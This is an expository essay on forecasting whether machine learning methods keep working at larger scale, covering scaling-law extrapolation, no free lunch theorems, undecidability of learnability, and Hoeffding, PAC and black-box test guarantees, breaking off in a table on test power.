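# Predicting Whether a Machine Learning Method Will Keep Working

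## What a prediction about a method has to extrapolate

A machine learning method is a procedure for producing models from data. It includes an architecture (the general form of the function that turns inputs into outputs), a training algorithm that adjusts the function's numerical parameters, and a way of using the data. Running a method once on one set of data produces one fitted model. Researchers can only test fitted models, but they usually want to know whether the method will keep producing good models with more computing power, newer data or a different task.

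Suppose a team is about to train a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. The team has two candidate methods but money for only one full-size run, which can cost millions of dollars, according to MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*. So it tries both methods on small models and uses the results to choose one for the large run. Small runs are much cheaper because compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) grows with the square of model size when model size and training data grow in proportion. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million.

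A small experiment can give the wrong answer about which method will work better at full scale. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a case in which experimenters added genre information to a film recommendation model and counted how often a suitable film appeared among its top ten suggestions. With the genre information, the model did worse in a small run but significantly better on the full data. Half the data would have given a more conclusive answer than a tenth, but a team can't know beforehand how much is enough. The paper proposes running a series of small experiments and extrapolating the trend.

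### Loss, held-out data and hyperparameters

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the examples. For language models, the loss is the average surprise per token (a word or part of a word). A model can reach a low loss on its training data partly by memorising them, so researchers judge it on held-out data, which they kept out of training. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines the quantity of interest as the expected loss over the whole distribution of possible examples. Researchers can only estimate this from held-out data, because nobody has the whole distribution. The definition also assumes that training examples and future examples come from the same source. When they don't, researchers call it distribution shift.

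Hyperparameters are settings the researcher chooses before training starts, such as the learning rate, which fixes how large a step the training algorithm takes at each adjustment. They matter here because two methods are always compared at particular settings. Lourie and colleagues found no regular relation between model size and loss when they tried 4 configurations per size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used small models to rank candidate training sets and compared the order with that of large models. The rank correlation (1 means the same order) was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 for all three small architectures at learning rates under 0.0001. The candidate sets were the same throughout, so a poor result in a small run may reflect the settings more than the option being tested.

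### Four directions

A method may have to keep working at a larger scale, with more parameters and more compute. The team above faces this problem, and it also arises in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared post-training algorithms on models of several sizes and found that rankings at 3 billion parameters or fewer did not predict behaviour at 7 billion. It therefore advises practitioners to test at the size they will deploy.

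It may also have to keep working with more data at a fixed model size. In one experiment, *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) fitted curves to the first 120 billion tokens of a 2-billion-parameter model's training, then continued training to about 200 billion. The prediction was close for three of the four learning rates. The fourth was too small for the model, and its fitted curve kept falling steeply when it should have flattened. More training data can even make held-out performance worse. Viering and Loog collect cases of this, and *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) points out that they contradict all the usual formulas for learning curves, which plot performance against the amount of data.

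A researcher can plot error against the number of training examples and extend the line, but there is no such axis for new tasks or new kinds of data. For example, there is no agreed scale for saying that one new hospital's X-rays are twice as far from the training data as another's. Predictions about new tasks and data therefore rest on a judgement about which features of the old data will also appear in the new.

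The remaining direction of extrapolation is to later systems, which differ from today's in size, data, training algorithm and use all at once. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) warns that a change in optimisation or in the data distribution can change the curve itself, so even a well-supported curve may stop applying. The team with two methods faces some of this problem too if its engineers alter the data or the training schedule between the last small run and the large one.

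### Two curves through the same points

Extrapolation means using a fitted curve outside the range of the data it was fitted to. The curve is most often a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same factor. In the early 1990s, Cortes and colleagues fitted power laws to the results of two neural networks on small samples. According to the survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, these were the earliest known fits of this kind, and they predicted performance on 60,000 examples almost perfectly.

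Under a power law with no added constant, the error falls towards zero. Adding a constant makes it level off at a floor, which researchers call the irreducible error (or irreducible loss). Viering and Loog find that the version with a constant often fits well, and they think a non-zero floor seems necessary in any challenging real-world problem.

The two versions can look the same in the data. Suppose a classifier is trained on n examples, and its error is the share of held-out examples it gets wrong.

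| Training examples (n) | 0.40 × (n/1000)^−0.15 | 0.05 + 0.35 × (n/1000)^−0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10,000 | 28.3% | 28.1% |
| 100,000 | 20.0% | 20.3% |
| 10,000,000 | 10.0% | 11.7% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5.0% | 7.9% |

Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, the range a small experiment might cover, the two curves differ by less than 0.3 percentage points. A test on 10,000 held-out examples has a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5 points at these error rates, which is too large to distinguish the curves. At a billion examples, one curve gives an error of 5.0% and the other 7.9%. A team that announces either figure is assuming something about the floor that it did not get from its measurements. It might have other grounds for the assumption, such as knowing that the people who labelled the examples disagree about one in twenty of them. A larger test set would narrow the range of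 plausible floors. A run at ten million examples would probably show which of these two curves is the better fit, but not whether the error levels off at some lower value with more examples.

Error bands cover only some of the ways a forecast can be wrong. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* gives a synthetic example in which the 90% band around the forecast widens with distance from the pilot runs. But that band assumes the floor and the power law are correct, so it accounts for noise in the measurements and not for error from a wrong floor.

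Lourie and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with real models. They fitted several independent scaling laws (curves of this kind for loss against model size and data), each to 128 runs at sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but separated further out, because estimates of the irreducible error (the curve's floor) varied widely from sample to sample. They then compared two designs of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The designs differ in whether the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, come before each processing step (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). With a separate floor for each design, the fitted curves showed post-norm eventually overtaking pre-norm, somewhere beyond the sizes tested, but with a shared floor pre-norm stayed ahead. Lourie and colleagues prefer pre-norm, partly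 because it scaled better close to the data, where they trust the curves, and partly because post-norm was harder to tune. That is a sensible way to decide, but the prediction for very large models still depends on the assumption about the floor.

David Hume raised the general difficulty in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, where he asked of past experience "why this experience should be extended to future times, and to other objects". Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, presents his argument as a dilemma. An inference from observed cases to unobserved ones presupposes that the unobserved resemble the observed. Pure reasoning cannot establish this, since nature could change course without contradiction, and an appeal to the past success of such inferences presupposes the same resemblance. Machine learning is automated induction, as *The Past and Future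 of AI Scientists* (2026) puts it, and its practical success has not removed the problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the statistical version, concluding from the no free lunch theorems that without assumptions there is no guarantee of low error on new data. Hume thought only a fool or a madman would reject experience as a guide, and the problem is no reason for the team to ignore its small runs. But the team does need to know what it is assuming when it extrapolates from those runs to the large one, and whether a somewhat larger run could test that assumption.

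### Bounds, forecasts and rankings

Predictions about a method come in three forms, which require different amounts of knowledge. The first is a guaranteed bound, a theorem that the error will not exceed a certain value if certain conditions hold, usually with a stated probability. These bounds are often loose. Viering and Loog explain that the bounds of classical learning theory cover the worst possible distribution of data, and that the error on the distribution a team actually faces can fall much faster with more data. If the theory guarantees at most 30% error for both methods, the guarantee does not help the team choose between them.

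A prediction can be a point forecast, such as 7.9% error at a billion examples, or only a ranking of which of two methods will do better. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures the two separately. Prediction error is the gap between the forecast and the true value, as a fraction of the true value. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of options, such as two datasets, that rank in the same order with small models as with large ones.

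A ranking can be right when both forecasts behind it are wrong, because it depends only on the difference between them. Suppose the true error of method A follows the right-hand curve in the table, with its 5% floor, and that of method B follows the same curve with 0.30 in place of 0.35. The team overlooks the floor and fits a pure power law to each method's results at 1,000 and 100,000 examples. At a billion examples, it forecasts errors of 5.2% for A and 4.8% for B, but the true errors are 7.9% and 7.5%. Both forecasts are about 2.7 points too low, which is several times the gap between the methods. The team still picks the better method because overlooking the floor lowered both forecasts by nearly the same amount.

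This works only while the methods share their errors. If A had a lower floor than B, the curves would eventually cross and the ranking would reverse. Crossing is common in older kinds of machine learning. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with decision trees, which classify by a branching series of tests. The learning curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression better on small samples and the trees better on large ones. Even forecasts within 1% of the true loss can put two methods in the wrong order if their losses differ by half a percent.

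### How to score a prediction

A team should write down its prediction before the result exists, because even an honest person who already knows the outcome can choose the curve or the subset of runs that leads to it. The model card of Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of a series of openly released language models, describes a prediction registered in advance. The developers used a scaling law for the smaller models in the series, which start at 3 × 10^18 operations, to predict the final loss of their largest run, at 10^23.

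The prediction also needs an error range. If the team forecasts 7.9% and gets 8.3%, nobody can say whether the forecast failed unless the team stated beforehand how large a miss it expected. Part of that range comes from chance. Training starts from random numbers generated from a number called the seed, and a different seed gives a somewhat different model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports a standard deviation of 2.01 percentage points between runs of one algorithm at 3 billion parameters. That figure comes from two seeds, too few for a precise estimate, but it is large enough to cast doubt on a one-point advantage in a single run.

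A forecast should also be compared with a simpler rule. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law for particle-physics models to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 operations and used it to predict the loss of five models trained afterwards. The average error was 0.26% and the largest 0.66%. Loss often changes slowly with scale, so a crude guess, such as repeating the loss of the largest model so far, can also come within a few percent. Testing that guess on the same five models would show how much more accurate the scaling law was. A more complex forecast can also inherit errors from a simpler one. The neural network in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) predicts a correction to a standard scaling law. At the largest size, about 1.07 billion parameters, its forecasts tended to be too high, partly because the standard law's were.

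Waiting for a new large run takes time and money, so researchers often use a backtest, which fits the forecasting rule only to earlier models or those trained with less compute, then scores it on later models or those trained with more. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, gathered losses and test results for 485 published models, data that makes such backtests possible. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict the success rate of Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, on a set of problems, raising the limit on those models' compute step by step. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within a factor of about a hundred of Pythia-12B's compute. When the fit included only models below that range, the error grew and the fitted parameters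 became unreliable.

Backtests can also mislead, because a researcher can try many rules on the same past results and keep the one that did best. Lourie and colleagues guard against this by dividing their models by size. They fit the curve on models with 4 to 34 million parameters, validate it on models with 67 to 134 million, and run the final test at 268 million. But existing models cannot test a rule over a wider range than they cover, so a rule that has predicted well across a factor of a hundred in compute is still untested across a factor of ten thousand.

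## Proofs that no method and no test works in every case

Theorists have proved that no method learns well from all data, and that no procedure can examine every method and determine whether it will learn. Backtests would matter much less if such a method or procedure existed. How much these proofs matter to a team choosing between two methods depends on which data and methods they cover.

### No free lunch

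The best-known results of this kind are the no free lunch theorems. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares learning algorithms by their error on inputs outside the training set. It shows that for any two algorithms A and B, loosely speaking, A beats B on as many possible problems as B beats A.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A learner has to predict whether a bowl will be tasty from its temperature (hot or cold), colour (bright or dull) and smell (reeking or not), which makes eight possible bowls. Suppose the learner has tried five of them and none was tasty. There are eight ways to label the remaining three as tasty or not. The table compares a learner that expects the pattern to continue with one that expects it to reverse.

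| True labels of the three untried bowls | Errors if the learner predicts "not tasty" for all three | Errors if the learner predicts "tasty" for all three |
|---|---|---|
| None tasty (1 way) | 0 | 3 |
| One tasty (3 ways) | 1 | 2 |
| Two tasty (3 ways) | 2 | 1 |
| All tasty (1 way) | 3 | 0 |
| Average over the eight ways | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other set of three predictions gives the same average. One labelling matches all three predictions, three labellings match two of them, three match one, and one matches none. So a learner gets half of the untried bowls wrong on average, however it uses the five it has tried.

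The theorem also covers procedures for choosing between methods. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, trains each candidate method on the rest, repeats this with other parts held back, and picks the candidate with the lowest error on the held-back examples. Anti-cross-validation does the same but picks the candidate with the highest error. Both procedures are rules that turn data into predictions, so they have the same average error across all the problems the theorem covers.

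In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design algorithms. Smith's algorithms have done better on most problems so far. Yet there are as many possible worlds in which Jones's algorithms do better from now on as worlds in which Smith's do, even if Jones's only search at random. Smith's track record is therefore a reason to expect further success only if we also assume something about which worlds are likely.

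The equivalence holds when each answer is scored only as right or wrong. With other measures of error, such as squared error, Wolpert found that some algorithms do better than others before any data arrive. For example, if the labels are 0 and 1, a learner that always predicts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on every unseen input, while a learner that predicts either 0 or 1 each time averages 0.5. The first learner's advantage comes from hedging, and it would do equally well with no training data.

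In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready published a counterpart for optimization, where an algorithm looks for a low value of a function by evaluating it at one point after another. Averaged over all possible functions, an algorithm that moves downhill finds low values no faster than one that moves uphill. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which all algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of functions. The functions must be equally likely, and the set must be closed under permutation, meaning that reassigning the outputs of any function in the set to different inputs always gives another function in the set. A set of only smooth functions fails this condition, because most such reassignments make a smooth function jagged. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the classes of problems people meet in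 practice are unlikely to satisfy it.

### Whether all labellings should count equally

The oatmeal calculation gives equal weight to each of the eight labellings of the remaining three bowls. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. There are 256 ways to label all eight bowls, and if they are equally likely, each bowl's label is an independent coin toss. This assumes from the start that the bowls have nothing in common, so the first five labels carry no information about the other three, and the sixth bowl still has an even chance of being bad after five bad ones.

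Wolpert weights all problems equally as a device for counting, not as a claim that they are equally likely, and he warns that rejecting this weighting does not settle which algorithm to use. An algorithm's expected performance is a sum over all possible problems of the probability of each problem multiplied by the algorithm's performance on it. It therefore depends on how well the algorithm suits the problems that are likely to occur. Averaged over all possible sets of probabilities, the algorithms again perform equally well. The fact that real problems aren't random therefore does not by itself favour a team's own method.

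Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that learning theory can still justify some algorithms. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules chosen by the researcher. Empirical risk minimization, for instance, picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. For suitable sets of candidates, theorists can prove that with enough data it does nearly as well as the best candidate in the set. They cannot prove this for an algorithm that picks the candidate with the most errors. The proof justifies empirical risk minimization relative to the chosen set, but it doesn't show that the set contains a good rule. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly concludes that a preference for simple rules is justified only relative to a chosen set, because for any set there are situations in which none of its rules is good.

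### The reply from compressibility

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real data are compressible and that neural networks favour compressible patterns. They measure compressibility by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Almost all possible datasets have close to the maximum complexity. At most one string of bits in about 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than itself. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise.

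Goldblum and colleagues prove a no free lunch theorem that shows why no learner can do well on noise. On random labels, a classifier can beat guessing only by storing the labels. If describing the classifier takes K bits and there are n examples, its average loss can be at most about 0.69 × K/n lower than the loss from guessing. For a classifier of a million bits and 100 million random yes-or-no labels, the gain is at most 0.007, against a guessing loss of 0.693. On real data the gain is much larger. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables from many fields, and for most of the tables the compressed labels were much shorter than random labels would be.

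They then tested whether a preference for simplicity carries over from one field to another. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on the images. These networks are designed for photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are related, but the images had no such structure. The networks still predicted well, and a mathematical bound based only on the compressibility of the trained networks accounted for most of their accuracy. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas to generate them. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random parameters, tended to produce repetitive sequences.

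Another experiment combined GoogLeNet, a small image network that does well on small datasets, with ViT-B/16, a larger one that does better on large datasets. The combination included a penalty for relying on the larger network. It did well on both small and large datasets, so in that case nobody had to know in advance which network suited the amount of data.

This is good evidence against the idea, often drawn from the no free lunch theorems, that every field needs its own specially designed learner. But the reply assumes that future problems will be compressible in the same way as those already collected, and people mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern. Wolpert objected to earlier arguments of this type on similar grounds. In his view, they assume that problems with short descriptions are more likely, then show that some algorithms do better under that assumption, which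 is consistent with his theorems.

The two sides also disagree about cross-validation. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a researcher uses 20,000 held-out examples to pick the best of 100 million models, there is a probability above 99% that the model's error on new data from the same source will differ from its held-out error by less than 3.4 percentage points. Wolpert objects that guarantees like this treat the true rule as fixed and average over the datasets it might have produced, whereas a researcher has one dataset and doesn't know the rule. He argues that a researcher can't use such a guarantee to support a claim about unseen inputs, given the actual data, without assuming something about which rules are likely. In practice nearly everyone makes that assumption, including Wolpert, who finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation.

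A preference for simple patterns is of limited use in forecasting whether a method will keep working. If both of the team's candidates share this preference, it gives no reason to expect one of them to stay ahead. It also gives little protection against changes in the data, because a program for a rule that reverses after a certain date is only slightly longer than one for a rule that always holds.

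### Success in the end, at no known rate

The results so far assume a fixed amount of data, but a learner that can keep collecting examples can do better. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that some methods approach the lowest possible error on every distribution of data as the number of examples grows, a property called universal consistency. These include nearest-neighbour methods, which label a new input by looking at the most similar training examples.

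No learning algorithm's error is guaranteed to fall at a particular rate on every distribution. Luc Devroye published a result of this kind in 1982, and *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) credits the following version to a 1996 work by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. For any learning algorithm and any sequence of error rates that falls to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution, with a rule that labels every input correctly, on which the algorithm's expected error is at least as high as the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. The sequence could be 1/log₂(log₂ n), for example, which is 20% at a billion examples and still 17% at a billion billion.

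To see roughly why, suppose that in the oatmeal case there are infinitely many kinds of bowl, most of them rare. After any number of tastings, some share of future bowls will be of kinds the learner has never tried, and for some labelling of those kinds it will get about half of those bowls wrong. We can make the untried share shrink as slowly as we like by spreading the probability over more and more rare kinds.

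Measuring a learning curve up to a million examples therefore isn't enough to rule out a very slow decline afterwards. A team also needs to know something about the data, such as a limit on how much of the total probability lies in rare cases.

Bousquet and colleagues studied what changes if one knows that the correct rule belongs to a particular class of rules, or that rules in the class come arbitrarily close to it. They looked for a guarantee that the error is at most C × R(cn), where n is the number of examples, R is a rate that holds for every distribution consistent with the class, and the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. For yes-or-no labels without noise, and leaving aside trivial classes, they proved that there are only three possibilities: the best rate is exponential (e^−n), the best rate is linear (1/n), or no rate holds for every distribution.

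Any finite class has an exponential rate. If ε is the smallest nonzero error rate of any rule in the class, each faulty rule gets all n training examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. For a class of 1,000 rules, the chance that at least one faulty rule does so is at most 1,000 × (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 10%, this bound falls to 5% after 94 examples, but with ε at 0.1% it takes about 9,900. The team doesn't know ε, which depends on the distribution, so it can't predict the error at a given sample size from the exponential rate alone.

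Threshold rules illustrate the difference between exponential and linear rates. A threshold rule answers "yes" for every number at or above some cut-off. The best rate is linear if the cut-off can be any real number, and exponential if it must be a positive whole number. Bousquet and colleagues explain the difference with a tree of questions, in which each question asks for the label of one input and every sequence of answers must fit some rule in the class. With real cut-offs, the questions can go on forever because there is always another number between the highest known "no" and the lowest known "yes". With whole numbers, a single "yes" leaves only finitely many possible cut-offs, so the questions run out. A class has an exponential rate exactly when it has no such infinite tree. A richer kind of tree, which asks about more inputs at each level, separates the linear classes from those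 with no guaranteed rate. A team that assumes nothing faces the class of all rules, which has no guaranteed rate.

The number three is specific to this setting. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied learners that pick any rule with the fewest training errors, and found a fourth possible rate, log(n)/n. Bousquet and colleagues had already found classes for which an exponential rate is achievable but some of these learners are arbitrarily slow. In regression, where the answer is a number, there are infinitely many possible rates under absolute loss, according to *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026). The three rates are compatible with the power laws that researchers fit to real learning curves, such as an error proportional to n^−0.15. The rates describe the best guarantee across all distributions consistent with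 a class, and the curve for one method on one distribution can have other shapes.

### When more data make a method worse

Learning curves can also rise, as in the cases that Viering and Loog collected. Viering, Mey and Loog have studied how this happens. A constructed example shows that it takes very little to make a curve rise.

A method fits a straight line through the origin by least squares, choosing the slope with the smallest total squared error on the training data. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the input is 0.1 and the correct output is 1. In the remaining case, the input and the correct output are both 1. A sample that contains only common cases gives a slope of 10, which fits those cases exactly but predicts 10 instead of 1 for the rare one. The line's average squared error over the whole distribution is 0.081. A small sample that includes a rare case gives a slope much closer to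 1, and the line is wrong on nearly every future input.

More data makes it more likely that the sample includes a rare case. The expected squared error rises from 0.082 with one training example to 0.087 with ten and 0.095 with a hundred. With a thousand examples, the rare cases usually appear in roughly their true proportion, and the error falls to 0.079. It approaches a limit of 0.074 as more examples are added. A team that stopped at a hundred examples would conclude that more data makes this ordinary statistical method worse.

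### No algorithm decides what is learnable

*Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every class of rules, whether the class is learnable. The paper uses a standard definition, under which a class is learnable if, for any accuracy and any level of confidence below certainty, some number of examples is enough whatever the distribution, and that number grows only moderately as the required accuracy and confidence rise. A class meets this definition exactly when it has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

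The proof relies on the halting problem. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer program, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop. Caro turns questions about stopping into questions about learning:

1. Take any Turing machine M. The inputs to be labelled are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. Start with every labelling that gives the label 1 to only finitely many numbers. Change each labelling as follows: at the number n, keep the label if M is still running after n steps, and replace it with 0 if M has stopped by then. The changed labellings form the class.
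3. If M stops after exactly K steps, the rules in the class can differ only on the first K numbers. The VC dimension is K, so the class is learnable. For K = 3 the class has eight rules, one for each way of labelling three inputs.
4. If M never stops, nothing in step 2 changes, and the class can label any finite set of numbers in every possible way. The VC dimension is infinite, so the class is not learnable.
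5. A program can write the code for the class from the code for M without knowing whether M stops. An algorithm that decided learnability for every class would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The same construction also shows that no algorithm can sort all classes by how fast they can be learned. In the theory of Bousquet and colleagues, the class is finite and has an exponential rate if M stops, but has no guaranteed rate if M never stops.

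Caro also shows how to construct, from any suitable system of axioms, a class that is learnable exactly when the axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system containing elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If the system is consistent, then, its class is learnable, but the system cannot prove that the class is learnable.

An earlier result by Ben-David and co-authors (2019) is often mentioned alongside Caro's, but it concerns a single question rather than an infinite family of them. They defined a learning problem called "estimating the maximum" and showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute that a particular case of it is learnable. Their proof depends on the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, while Caro's needs only whole numbers and computable rules. Sterkenburg (2022)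 reports in *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* that Ben-David and co-authors traced the problem to a definition of learnability that requires a learning function but not one a computer could carry out. Requiring an algorithm would exclude their example but would not remove undecidability, because Sterkenburg shows that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a computable learner exists.

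Caro's argument uses Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Learning successfully is a property that some programs have and others lack. Caro points out that his result does not follow directly from Rice's theorem, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program defines a class of rules at all. The algorithm he considers has an easier task because it receives only valid classes, but it still cannot exist.

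Sehra, Flores and Montañez studied the more practical question of whether a model trained by a given algorithm on a given dataset will underfit, that is, fail to capture the pattern in the data. Caro reports that they connected this question to the halting problem and showed that it too is undecidable in general.

### Undecidable and intractable

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every case correctly, however long it runs, and intractable if such an algorithm exists but takes too long to be useful. Rice's theorem covers arbitrary programs, which may run for ever. It does not make every question about a neural network undecidable, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. A fixed network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs of a given size, so one could in principle run the network on all of them.

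Checking every possible input can take far too much computation. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. The finite versions of Caro's problem can also take too much computation. Trying every subset gives the VC dimension of a finite class on a finite set of inputs, but Caro cites results that make a fast general algorithm unlikely, especially when the class is given as a compact circuit rather than a full list of rules. An exhaustive check also needs the correct answer for every input, and nobody has those answers for future data.

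This also holds for language models that write out long chains of reasoning, as long as their memory is limited. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer has a finite context length (the amount of text it can take into account at once), so even with such reasoning it is not a full Turing machine. A model that could run indefinitely and write to unlimited external storage would be closer to the arbitrary programs that Rice's theorem covers.

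For the team with two methods, the question of which one gives the lower loss is decidable. Each large run has a fixed budget and will end, so the team can train both models and measure their losses, to within the error of a finite test set. The team wants to find the answer with less compute than that, and neither the halting problem nor Rice's theorem bears on whether a few small runs will be enough.

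The order of the claims in the other theorems matters for the same reason. For every learner there is a problem on which it fails, but the problem depends on the learner. In one version that Goldblum and colleagues describe, another learner solves that problem perfectly. The proof of the slow-rate theorem likewise constructs a bad distribution for a given algorithm, and the team's data did not arise that way. Caro's theorem also allows proofs about individual classes. For example, if M is a machine that plainly stops after three steps, anyone can verify that its class has eight rules and is learnable. The theorems rule out a procedure that needs no knowledge of the method or the data, but a forecast for one method on one kind of data is still possible if the team can say what it knows about them.

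## Guarantees that hold under stated assumptions

The strongest guarantee in everyday use requires only a held-out test. It applies to one fitted model, on new data from the same source as the test data.

### Testing one fitted model

If a fitted classifier gets 12% of 10,000 held-out examples wrong, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far this figure is likely to be from the model's true error. With each wrong answer counted as 1 and each right one as 0, the test error p̂ is the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1, and the true error p is the expected value of each.

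1. For any s > 0, p̂ exceeds p by t or more exactly when e^(sn(p̂ − p)) is at least e^(snt). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected value of e^(sn(p̂ − p)) divided by e^(snt).
2. Because the examples are independent, that expected value is a product of n factors, one for each example. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e^(s²/8), whatever p is.
3. The probability is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snt). This is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²).
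4. The same argument covers a test error that is too low, so the probability of a miss of t or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting this probability to 5% gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.0136 for 10,000 examples. The team can say with 95% confidence that the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of 12%. The usual interval based on the standard error is narrower, about 0.6 points either way, but it relies on an approximation and on the error rate being low. Hoeffding's interval holds for every error rate and for a model of any size.

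The guarantee holds only if the test examples are independent draws from the distribution the model will be used on. If the 10,000 examples are X-rays from 200 patients, with 50 near-identical images each, the team has only about 200 independent examples, and the interval grows to almost 10 points either way. The team must also fix the model before seeing the test results. If it tests 100 models on 10,000 independent examples and keeps the best, the interval has to hold for all 100 at once, which widens it to 2.0 points either way.

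### How many training examples are enough

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework from the 1980s, gives a guarantee before training begins. It gives a number of training examples that is enough for the error to be at most ε ("approximately") with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"), whatever the distribution of the data. In the previous section's example of 1,000 rules, ε was an unknown property of the distribution. If ε is instead the error the team is willing to tolerate, say 10%, the same calculation shows that after 94 examples, with 95% confidence, every rule that fits all of them has a true error below 10%.

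Most classes of interest contain infinitely many rules. For these, the VC dimension d from Caro's proof replaces the logarithm of the number of rules. If some rule in the class is perfect, on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, and in the worst case no learner can succeed with many fewer. If no rule is perfect and the learner must come within ε of the best one, the denominator becomes ε². A linear classifier with 100 features has a VC dimension of 101. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, and leaving out constant factors, it needs about 10,000 examples if some rule is perfect and about a million if none is.

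For large neural networks these numbers are of little use. The VC dimension of a standard network grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters, so with a billion parameters and a tolerance of 10%, the bound requires roughly ten billion labelled examples. Many networks have more parameters than training examples and can fit any labels, even random ones. Their VC dimension is at least as large as the training set, so a perfect fit to the training data guarantees nothing about new data. Such networks often predict well anyway. The bound has to cover every rule the network could represent, including those that training on real data never reaches. Bounds that use a property of the particular trained network, such as the compressibility bound of Goldblum and colleagues, can be much tighter. But a team that has already trained its model can get a better answer from a held-out test.

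### Testing the method that produced the model

A held-out test gives no such interval for the method. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, point out that researchers often claim that a method "performs well" on a problem when they have tested only one fitted model. The method's error at training size n is the average error of the models it would produce, taken over random seeds and all the training sets of n examples the source might have supplied. A hospital that will deploy one model needs to know that model's error, but a researcher who recommends the method to other hospitals is making a claim about the average.

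Luo and Barber ask what a black-box test can establish about a method's error from N examples. Such a test may run the method any finite number of times on subsets of the data, altered data or synthetic data, and may choose each run based on the results of earlier ones. It may examine the fitted models but not the method's code. It then either certifies that the method's error at training size n is below a threshold τ, or does not. Cross-validation is one such test. A test is valid if, for every method and every distribution, the probability of a false certificate is at most α. Its power is the probability that it certifies a method whose error is below τ.

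When the loss has no upper limit, the power of a valid black-box test is never more than α, so the team might as well issue certificates at random. Squared error has no upper limit, and neither does the usual loss of a language model, which can give the correct next token a probability as close to zero as you like. For a loss with an upper limit, and data that can take infinitely many values, Luo and Barber prove that

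power ≤ α × (1 + (τ − R)/(Rmax − τ))^(N/n),

where R is the method's true error and Rmax is the largest error that any model could have on the same data. (The exact statement includes a small correction to τ that vanishes as N grows.) The table applies the formula to a method with a true error of 10%, with α at 5% and Rmax at 100%.

| Available data as a multiple of the training size (N/n) | Highest possible power, threshold 50% | Highest possible power, threshold 20% |
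|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 16% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 94% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 16% |
| 20 | 100% | 53% |

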